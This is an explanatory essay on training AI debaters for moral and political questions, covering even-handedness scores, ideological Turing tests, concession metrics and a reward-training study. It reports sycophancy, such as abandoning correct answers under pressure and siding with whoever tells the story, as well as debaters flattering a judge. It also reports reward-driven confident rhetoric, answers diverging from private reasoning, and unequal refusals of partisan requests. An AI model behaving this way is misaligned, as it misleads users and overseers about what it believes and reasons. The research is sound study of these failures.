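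Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In an April 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Claude Opus 5.

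The latest figures are higher still. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had each scored 99%. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, so its account deserves some caution. It says the Anthropic pages it checked don't state how many pairs the new evaluation used, which model graded them, or how uncertain the result is.

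The site also ran its own test on 36 pairs, with graders from outside Anthropic. They judged the responses of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs, which is consistent with a true rate from 82% to 100%. In repeated trials of one email request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once. A difference like that is unequal treatment, even if the model describes Republicans well when it does answer.

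High scores on these tests don't show that a model would pass an ITT, because the grader compares two responses with each other and nobody asks people who hold the views whether the responses describe those views accurately. A model could get full marks for equally long and equally well-sourced accounts of two positions even if people on both sides said that neither account resembled what they thought. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, acting as graders, agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But graders that agree with each other may still miss mistakes that a meat-eater would notice immediately in an account of their own position.

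Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes mistakenly passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a meat-eater asks for a defence of eating meat and gets a courteous paragraph about how complicated the subject is, they won't think the model has made their case.

One of Anthropic's other measures may conflict with the ITT. It tracks how often a response acknowledges the opposing view, judged by words such as "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of its responses, more than any other model tested. Acknowledging the other side may be good practice when someone wants a balanced answer, but a real meat-eater explaining why they like roast lamb doesn't usually mention the case for veganism. A model that can't leave out such caveats would therefore be easy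 to spot as an impostor.

Anthropic also trains its models to have certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. An ITT instead asks a model to pass as someone who holds a particular view. A model can learn to do both, but practice at sounding like neither side doesn't prepare it to sound like one of them.

### Stating a view and volunteering it

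In an ITT, the tester tells the model which view to state. Most people who ask a chatbot a political question don't specify a view, so it also matters which views the model brings up by itself. In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as a conservative model, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

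These results are compatible with the high scores for even-handedness, though the two tests covered different versions of the models. A model that is asked once about the death penalty may give only the case against it. If one user then asks for the case for the death penalty and another asks for the case against, the model may write two equally good essays. It can argue both sides well, but it may not offer both unless asked. Training that improves the essays may not change the first response.

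OpenAI draws this distinction in its definition of political bias, which counts one-sided coverage as bias when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. By that standard, the GPT-5.5 answers look like a problem, but a debater's one-sided speech does not if the trainer assigned the side.

People seem to want descriptions of views much more often than a model's opinion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of conversations in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. Questions about where a candidate stood were more common. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) adds that some users wanted to weigh the arguments for and against a policy. A model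 that caricatures one side can influence those users without offering any opinion.

The arguments a model raises unprompted matter less when it is a debater, because the trainer assigns the sides, but they may matter a good deal when it is the judge. A model that mentions only the case against eating meat when asked an open question may be a poor judge of the case for eating meat. Its ITT score wouldn't reveal this, because the model might describe that case perfectly well when told to.

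### Whose acceptance counts

An ITT needs a panel of people who hold the view in question, and somebody has to choose them. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a related standard, "maximum equal approval", for answers that cover several sides at once. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

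Suppose a model writes three summaries of the meat debate, and a survey gives these invented results:

| Summary | Vegetarians who approve | Meat-eaters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 70% | 65% |

If the percentages must be exactly equal, the second summary wins, although both groups prefer the third. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which suggests a better rule. Write $a_V(x)$ and $a_M(x)$ for the shares of vegetarians and meat-eaters who approve of summary $x$, and choose the summary that maximises

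$$\min\big(a_V(x),\, a_M(x)\big).$$

The lowest approval is 40% for the first summary, 60% for the second and 65% for the third, so the third wins. Vegetarians count as much as meat-eaters under this rule even though there are far fewer of them.

Stray prefers asking whether each side feels fairly represented to training a model to leave people's opinions unchanged. He cites an experiment in which talking to language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away, but this would mean training the model to keep people from changing their minds, if necessary by withholding good arguments. A debate exists to give the judge reasons to change their mind, so it would be pointless under that standard. Stray's standard leaves the judge free to do so.

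But people who hold a view often disagree with each other about it, and one account may not satisfy both the philosophers who defend eating meat and other meat-eaters. A debater trying to please both may say something vague, like the remark about freedom of choice. It would be better to treat them as two groups and let A describe each group's view in turn. That takes more space, and somebody has to decide when to stop dividing, because every group has its own dissenters. One workable rule is to divide a group only when its members would reject each other's accounts.

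Very small groups are harder to survey. If a trainer can find only ten people who hold a view and seven accept A's account, the true rate of acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Those ten may also be unusual, since people who hold rare views and answer surveys about them are often activists. The trainer could check A's account against what the group has published, though that gives the group's writers more influence than its other members. For a rare view, this is probably still the best evidence available, and the trainer can give the score less weight.

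People who hold a view can also be dishonest when they judge an account of it. If meat-eaters know that A is arguing against them, they may reject an accurate account in the hope of getting a more flattering one. Brand and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing outsiders' reasons with insiders' and not saying which were which. A meat-eater who wanted to punish A would then have to guess which account A had written.

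### Repugnant views and false balance

Stallworth's success with the Klan raises a problem with rewarding a model for passing an ITT. A model that could do the same could write convincing racist propaganda, and the trainer would need racists to judge its output. Anthropic's aim allows exceptions because it covers only "most" viewpoints.

The best reply is that understanding a repugnant view often helps the people who oppose it. Stallworth needed to know how Klan members thought to investigate them, and someone who wants to talk a relative out of racism needs to know what attracted the relative to it. A model could meet this need with a description, such as "members believe the government has abandoned them", without writing a recruitment speech. People who hold the view can check whether the description is accurate. But Caplan's version of the test requires a statement as persuasive as a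 holder's own, so a trainer who accepted descriptions would be using a weaker test.

Restricting debates to contested moral questions, on which informed people disagree, also keeps out many repugnant views. But someone still has to decide which views to exclude, and that can't be left to the other side. If one side's disgust were enough to exclude a view, there would be no debate about eating meat. Vegans in the experiment by Brand and colleagues gave arguments against veganism an average rating of 2.27 out of 7, and some vegetarians think that eating meat is as bad as the worst things people do to each other.

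Another worry is false balance. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the Washington Post test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model that always presents two sides may make a settled question look open. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. A test that only checks whether both sides are present would count this answer as balanced, no matter how few people hold the view.

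An ITT is less exposed to this because it tests only whether an account of a view is accurate, not whether the view is true. But people can hold a view for false reasons. Many believe they would become ill without meat, for example. If A reports this belief accurately, meat-eaters will accept the account, and the judge may conclude that plant diets are dangerous. Leaving the belief out would misrepresent the people who hold it.

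A can say that meat-eaters hold the belief and then add that many people stay healthy without meat. Stray's definition only requires meat-eaters to say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the answer may include other perspectives too. But some meat-eaters may refuse to approve an answer that tells them they are wrong. A trainer can avoid this by showing the panel A's description before A adds the correction, then showing the judge both the description and the correction.

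## Do AI debaters concede to good objections or to pressure?

A debater that describes meat-eaters accurately may still ignore their good points or give in to their bad ones. Debater A could concede an objection because it is sound, or because debater B sounds certain, has repeated it three times, or seems to have the judge on its side. The words "You're right" don't show why A conceded, so a trainer has to compare A's responses to sound and unsound objections.

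### Counting the wrong concessions too

Concession discrimination makes this comparison by subtracting one rate from the other:

$$D = P(\text{concedes} \mid \text{sound}) - P(\text{concedes} \mid \text{unsound}).$$

Suppose a yielding debater concedes to 80% of sound objections and 75% of unsound ones, while a selective debater concedes to 55% and 10%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the yielding debater a score of 5 points and the selective debater 45. The yielding debater looks humbler because it concedes more often, but its concessions hardly depend on whether the objection is sound. If both debaters receive equal numbers of sound and unsound objections, 85% of the selective debater's concessions go to sound ones, compared with 52% of the yielding debater's. A judge therefore learns almost nothing about whether an objection is sound when the yielding debater concedes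 to it.

A trainer should still look at both rates, because a debater that concedes 95% of sound objections and wrongly concedes 50% of unsound ones also scores 45. The score is also unreliable without a lot of data. With 20 objections of each kind, chance alone could easily move the selective debater's score by 25 points in either direction, and a single debate may contain only three or four objections.

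On a moral question, the score can cover only the parts of an objection that a judge can check. Suppose B says, "Growing crops kills more animals than grazing cattle does, and a mouse's death matters as much as a cow's." A should concede the claim about the number of deaths if the figures support it and contest it if they don't. The comparison of a mouse with a cow is a disputed moral premise, so A's answer to it doesn't affect the score. A trainer could give A the same objection twice, once with a correct figure and once with an invented one, and see whether A concedes only when the figure is correct. A high score would show that A responds to facts and logic, but not that it has good moral judgement.

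### Verdicts that move

The experiments closest to moral debate don't sort objections in this way. They record whether a model changed its verdict, and leave open why.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. They chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. In one format, two models gave verdicts and explanations simultaneously, read each other's answers and answered again, until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

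OpenAI's GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of the dilemmas when it faced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6% when it faced Gemini 2.0 Flash. Against GPT-4.1, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. When Claude and Gemini faced each other, each changed in about a third. These rates don't show that GPT-4.1 was stubborn or that the other two were open-minded, because GPT-4.1 may have given better reasons, or the others may have given way to an opponent that wouldn't change its verdict.

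GPT-4.1 readily adopted an opponent's verdict if it hadn't yet given its own, but almost never if it had, which suggests that it was responding to more than the soundness of the arguments. In a second format, the models took turns, so the second speaker read the first one's answer before giving its own. When GPT-4.1 followed Claude, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with only about 40% when Claude followed GPT-4.1. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each verdict already given in a round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same verdict by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and about 1, or no effect, for Claude.

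Some of the changes in verdict may not have been responses to the opponent, since a model that changes its answers erratically can look open-minded. Gemini's opening verdict in a debate matched the verdict it gave alone in only about 54% of dilemmas, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. In a further test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict most often, in 45% of dilemmas, yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement.

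When models came to agree, they also gave more similar reasons. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap in values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. This suggests that the models changed more than their verdicts, though a model that gave in to pressure would also have to give reasons for its new verdict, and could most easily repeat its opponent's.

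The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, also affected how often models changed their verdicts. The original prompt told models to put the correct verdict first and not to change theirs merely to reach agreement. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave agreement equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often, though GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. When they told the models to put convincing the opponent first, the models changed their verdicts less often, and the share of debates without agreement rose from 9–17% to 15–24%. Rewarding models for winning might well have a similar effect.

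They also told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 then invoked this value in 48% of its messages, up from 24%. The debates otherwise went much as before, and the models did not become noticeably more willing to change their minds.

### Facts and famous supporters

All three models date from early 2025, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen consider them outdated. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested some newer models, including GPT-5, released in August 2025. They asked each model to take a position on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to help with a risky request, had it argue with a model from another family, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%.

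In a second experiment, one model tried to persuade another using one of several techniques. Two of these roughly match the contrast between reasons and pressure. "Information" meant giving relevant facts, and "elite cues" meant saying that high-status people supported the view.

| Model | Changed after information | Changed after elite cues | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 64.4% | 8.3 |
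| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 15.1% | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 42.2% | −4.4 |

The last column is a crude measure related to concession discrimination. GPT-5 changed its position far more often than the others, but facts moved it only a little more than endorsements from famous people did. However, nobody graded the persuaders' facts, and an endorsement can be real evidence if the endorser knows the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's low figures partly reflect its tendency to refuse risky requests, which were the subject of half the questions.

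A model's actions can also differ from its stated position. Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choices in 40% of cases but its stated position in only 25%. Under persuasion, stated positions changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A debater might therefore refuse to concede a point but later act as if it had, or concede at once but act on the concession only much later.

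Models also changed their positions without anyone arguing with them. In one small test, xAI's Grok 4 read three conservative texts and changed its position on political topics in 90% of cases. The rate was the same when Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic, and those sentences on their own had the same effect. The general slant of the reading therefore seems to have been enough to change Grok 4's position, but the specific arguments may have been enough too.

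### Choosing the side the judge will like

A model can change sides before any argument is made if it is given a description of the judge. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models tended to choose the side that the described judge would prefer. For instance, a model that had favored duty over revenge might face a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. Without the description, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely abandoned their earlier answers.

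The models were instructed to convince the judge, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible tactic. It was neither a concession nor evidence that their views had changed. But a debater that chooses its side to suit the judge may choose its concessions in the same way, admitting what the judge already believes and contesting everything else. If the judge is wrong about farming, a debater that does this will concede the wrong objections.

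The debaters flattered a character, but the model that judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and not to play that character. When several debates covered the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that it relied heavily on its own prior beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also suggest a possible reason that the models' arguments against their own earlier answers got higher ratings for quality. People find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, though it is unclear whether this applies to language models. Whatever the cause, a judge can't assume that a debater believes the case it argues most clearly.

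### Growing more certain, and giving in to each other

Debaters with assigned sides may have the opposite problem to the models that changed their verdicts readily. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 public policy debates among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches, and the average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing.

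Two opposing debaters can't both have good reason to grow more confident as a debate goes on, because their chances of winning should add up to 100%. Yet in 61.7% of the debates, both finished by putting their own chance above 75%. Even when a model faced a copy of itself and the researchers told it that its chance was exactly 50%, its average estimate rose to 57.1% by the end. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

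Although these models were estimating whether they would win rather than whether they were right, overconfidence about winning matters for concessions because a debater has to judge how likely it is to fail if it contests an objection. In the earlier payoff example, A expected to fail 60% of the time if it denied that growing crops kills animals, so conceding was the better choice once the credit exceeded 2.8 points. If A wrongly thinks it will fail only 40% of the time, the threshold rises to $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 2 = 5.2$, and A would no longer concede for a credit of 5. Training could correct this mistake, since its rewards depend on the results of debates, but a prompt that only describes the rewards may not.

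When the goal is instead to agree on an answer, models may give in to each other. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophancy between debaters and defines it as putting harmony ahead of the task. Using questions with known answers, the study looked at debates that began with at least one debater right and another disagreeing. Its "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of these debates in which the group failed to agree on the right answer.

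The rate was 86% for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B answering commonsense questions. It would have been 50% if the copies had settled every dispute by tossing a coin. However, the rate also counts debates that end in continued disagreement, including those where a debater correctly stands its ground against a stubborn opponent, so it doesn't measure how often debaters gave in. The rate fell to 41% when a separate judge made the final decision.

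Yao and colleagues also used prompts to make debaters more or less agreeable, on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Groups of only peacemakers did worst, and mixed groups did best. A trainer who rewards both debaters for every concession will probably produce two peacemakers.

### Separating evidence from insistence

To learn whether a model responds to reasons, an experimenter has to vary the reasons and the pressure separately. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using four small open models and factual questions. If a model answered correctly, they said they thought the answer was something else and asked whether it was sure. If it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note that supported the right answer. The averages over four sets of questions roughly measure the two halves of concession discrimination.

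| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 36.6 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under bare pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 resembles the selective debater, because it made the fewest corrections but had by far the largest difference between the two rates. This difference is only approximate, because one rate comes from questions a model got right and the other from questions it got wrong.

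When Ma and colleagues also presented the same reference notes as the user's own opinion, beginning "I think", the models corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often. This figure is more relevant to debate, where evidence against one debater usually comes from the other. A debater may discount a sound objection because an opponent raised it.

This method requires the experimenter to know whether the model's first answer was right. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) avoids that requirement by using four versions of the same scenario for each proposition, with and without a relevant new fact, and with and without somebody pressing for a conclusion. The fact and the pressure both favour the same conclusion. The experimenter has to know only that the fact is relevant and which conclusion it favours.

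So the design suits moral questions. Suppose a model is considering whether it is wrong for most people in rich countries to eat meat. The new fact is a reliable count showing that harvesting crops kills more animals than the model had assumed. The pressure comes from a restaurant owner who says their business depends on the answer being no. The table gives invented figures for the probability the model assigns to "yes, it is wrong".

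| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 80% | 72% |
| New fact | 65% | 58% |

The fact lowers the probability by 15 points without pressure and by 14 with it, an average of $E = 14.5$. The pressure lowers it by 8 points without the fact and by 7 with it, an average of $P = 7.5$. Guo and Cui take the difference, $E - P$, which is 7 here, so the model responds more to the fact than to pressure from the restaurant owner. The difference doesn't measure whether the fact should lower the probability by 14.5 points, since that depends on how much the deaths of field animals count.

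The difference $E - P$ can also reward contrariness. If the model became more certain that eating meat is wrong whenever the restaurant owner pressed it, $P$ would be negative and $E - P$ would rise, though the model would still be reacting to pressure. Guo and Cui found that instructions that made models follow pressure less sometimes made them move against it. They tested small open models, mainly Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 36 scenarios. Broad differences between the models could change with the answer format and the neutral version used for comparison, so the results are a poor basis for ranking models.

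Evidence from debate questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking, is more encouraging. *SWAY* (2026) reports that prompting Claude Sonnet to reason step by step almost eliminated its tendency to agree with the answer a question presupposed. In a test on 100 questions, the model still agreed more when shown supporting evidence and less when shown refuting evidence. But a loaded question is mild pressure compared with an opponent who argues back for several rounds.

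*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets up harder cases. In one, a self-described Nobel laureate in economics insists that a universal basic income would reduce poverty, while the accompanying evidence points the other way. The paper counts an answer as sycophantic if it calls the evidence mixed. That is too strict for a contested question, because one passage of evidence seldom settles it and "mixed" may be the honest answer.

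These 2026 papers do not establish how this year's leading models behave. The small models used by Ma and colleagues and by Guo and Cui date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may be better at distinguishing evidence from insistence, or they may only be better at explaining why they gave in.

### Training a model to do both

Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under pressure, which is one way to try to reduce sycophancy, but the training often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 32.9 points less often after this training, but also corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often. The rate of corrections minus the rate of abandoned right answers therefore fell by about 21 points, although a test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement.

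On some questions, training the model to accept evidence also made it more likely to abandon right answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected its wrong answers 15.0 points more often but gave up right answers 11.7 points more often. Training models to accept evidence and resist pressure at the same time helped, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both for at least one of the four sets of questions. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same model components were involved in both behaviours, which may explain why changing one so often changes the other.

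Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had more success in an earlier experiment, reported in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generate several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether its answer was right and how many right answers followed from it later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples in which that reply stood firm and in which it gave way.

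Before balanced training, Llama 3.1 70B answered 73.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but only 40.1% after a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" After balanced training, it scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. A version trained only to resist persuasion also kept its answers, but it scored about 44% before and after the challenge, and its results varied widely between training runs. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

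The gain came with somewhat weaker resistance to false claims. When an adversary argued for such claims, the balanced version of Llama 3.1 70B accepted them 22.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the resist-only version and 60.8% for the original model. Training debaters to concede to sound objections may therefore make them concede slightly more often to unsound ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that how confident the other speaker sounded had little effect on whether the trained model changed its answer. The model switched when it already considered the other answer likely and its own unlikely. This works well for trivia, where a model's sense of what is likely often reflects what it knows. On the meat question, A would concede whatever it was already inclined to believe. If earlier training had left A thinking that a hen's death matters very little, A would concede as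 soon as B said so, and would resist a good argument that it matters a great deal.

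## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for arguing well?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could score each reply because trivia questions have right answers. On moral questions, a trainer has to reward the argument itself, in the hope that a model that argues well will also judge well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in October 2026. Their model learned to sound more decisive, but its moral judgement didn't improve.

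### A tournament of moral arguments

The model was trained on the 156 dilemmas from novels that passed the logic solver's check. Almost half of the original candidates came from *Les Misérables*, and the rest from *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The check keeps out dilemmas with an easy compromise, which the model could otherwise propose every time. But it treats both duties in a dilemma as absolute. If one duty is to keep a promise and the other is to prevent serious harm, the solver can't represent preventing harm as the more important duty.

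The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. In each of the resulting 780 prompts, they instructed the model to resolve a dilemma strictly through one framework. Under utilitarianism, for instance, the model had to argue from the good and bad consequences for everyone. The model therefore had to argue from an assigned position, as a debater does, but without an opponent.

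The model was a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with about 4.5 billion effective parameters. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared its own answers in pairs. It judged each of the 28 pairs in both orders, making 56 judgements per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The judge's instructions list fifteen questions about the quality of an argument, nearly all under three headings. Logic covers whether the premises are believable and support the conclusion. Rhetoric covers whether the argument is clear, credible and moving. Dialectic covers whether it helps resolve the issue in a way its audience would accept, and whether it rebuts likely counterarguments. The judge considers all fifteen questions, then names a winner under each heading and an overall winner. Only the overall winner affects the reward.

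A statistical model converts the results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer. The probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}},$$

where $\nu$ is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If $\nu$ were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The researchers then subtract a penalty from any answer that is long compared with the rest of its group, which gives a reward $r_i$. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the average of the other seven:

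$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

An answer earns a positive score by beating seven other attempts by the same model, whether or not its recommendation is right.

### More "must", less "although"

The model worked through the prompts twice, so the researchers could compare its earlier and later answers to the same dilemma on 101 features of the writing. Its use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, one of the largest changes. Much of this rise went along with longer answers. Adjusted for length, the increase was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

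Words that introduce a concession became less common. Use of "though" and "although" fell by 11% to 39%, depending on the framework, and use of "even if" and similar phrases fell by 30% to 50%. "Because" also became less common, while "thus" and similar words mostly became more common. On the meat question, an argument like "Eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, though growing crops kills some too" would become something like "We must stop eating meat."

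One dilemma in the training set concerned a public execution. Under the Kantian prompt, an early answer explained that human dignity has unconditional worth because people are rational. A later answer said that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus" before turning to Kant. It mentioned the opposing argument, that an execution might usefully frighten people, only to dismiss it.

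De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the new register prescriptive rather than dogmatic, because "can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one. The fall in "although" doesn't prove that the model conceded less, because it can concede a point without using that word, and the researchers counted words and sentence structures rather than concessions. Their figures compare the second pass with the first, so they leave out any changes that occurred during the first pass.

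The changes are linked fairly directly to the reward. Among the eight answers to each prompt, those with more uses of "must" and "should" tended to get higher rewards, and no other feature that changed consistently had a stronger positive link with the reward. Half of the features that changed consistently had a statistically significant link with the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction associated with higher rewards. Some changes were probably by-products. For example, bullet points became more common, although answers with more of them got slightly lower rewards.

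The model learned one confident way of writing that it could use for any framework, rather than a moral doctrine. Under all five frameworks, 86% of the features moved in the same direction, and the model even used Kantian vocabulary less often when arguing as a Kantian. The researchers warn that such training could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance. A trainer who assigns sides in a debate asks for something very close to such rationalisations.

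### Firmer verdicts and the same sycophancy

The researchers then gave the model moral questions from three existing tests. The table compares its results before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
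| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. A model whose verdict depends on which option comes first has no settled view of the dilemma, so halving the rate at which this happens is a gain in consistency. The model described slightly more of these dilemmas as ambiguous after training (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so it didn't become more consistent by ignoring the difficulty.

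The next three rows come from 1,391 posts by people seeking advice. The third row measures moral sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever is telling the story. The model read each dispute from both parties' perspectives, and it told both parties they were in the right almost as often after training as before.

Accepting a framing means answering within an assumption that the user hasn't justified. Suppose a father asks how to stop his daughter being so selfish about her vegetarian diet. A model that accepts his framing suggests ways to make her less selfish without addressing whether she is selfish. The trained model's grading of its own answers is a weak check, so the researchers had a larger Gemma model grade them too. The larger model flagged 54.3% of answers before training and 58.6% after. The two graders' rates before training differ by a factor of about ten, so neither reliably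 measures how often the model accepts a framing, but both rates rose after training.

The fables are the closest the study comes to questions with known answers, because each story has a reference moral. Accuracy on them fell by 3.1 points, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 4.8. The task is still quite different from answering contested moral questions, since a model only has to recognise the moral Aesop intended, not judge whether it is right.

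A model can become more consistent without judging better. Once a trainer has rewarded it for sounding decisive, a stable verdict is poor evidence of good judgement, because the model can give the same bad answer whichever side it reads first.

The untrained model also became more consistent when the researchers put four worked examples in its prompt. Even randomly chosen examples reduced reversals to 4.3%, lower than the rate after training, while the rate of siding with both narrators was 48.8%. Examples chosen to discourage these faults reduced reversals to 2.1% and siding with both narrators to 26.8%. But with those examples the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its answers, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with five without them.

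De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that decisiveness and acceptance of framings may have a common cause. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to find are in the prompt. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an opponent might help, because debater B has a reason to attack a premise that debater A took from the question without examining it.

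### Two variations on the training

The model reasoned privately before each answer, and in the main experiment the researchers applied the training only to the visible answer. They also ran two ablations, repeating the training with one change each time to find out which choices mattered. In one, they applied the training to the private reasoning as well. In the other, a model invented the dilemmas without using novels.

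Both variations kept the gain in consistency but left the model more sycophantic than the main experiment did, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. The invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes in style, and nearly as strongly. The model's use of "must" and "should" therefore came from the judge's preferences, not from Victor Hugo's writing.

Training the private reasoning as well changed the model's style less and recovered about two of the three points lost on the fables, but the model then accepted users' framings 5.8 points more often than in the main experiment.

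In the main experiment, answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words while private reasoning shrank from 392 to 265, and the two shared less vocabulary. Different words can express the same reasons, so this doesn't show that the answers misrepresented the reasoning, but it gives a trainer reason to check whether they did. If A accepts B's point about crops in its private reasoning but denies it in its speech, the judge sees only the denial.

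### What the judge was rewarding

The judge had looked trustworthy when the researchers tested it beforehand on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments whose quality other people had already rated. When the judge gave the same answer whichever argument came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. That rose to 93.3% where people strongly preferred one argument. The larger Gemma model did only slightly better.

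On those human arguments, the small judge's overall choice matched its choice for rhetoric more often than its choice for dialectic or logic, which suggested that training would mainly reward rhetoric. On the model's own answers, however, the overall ranking correlated most closely with the ranking for dialectic (0.94 on average), followed by logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53).

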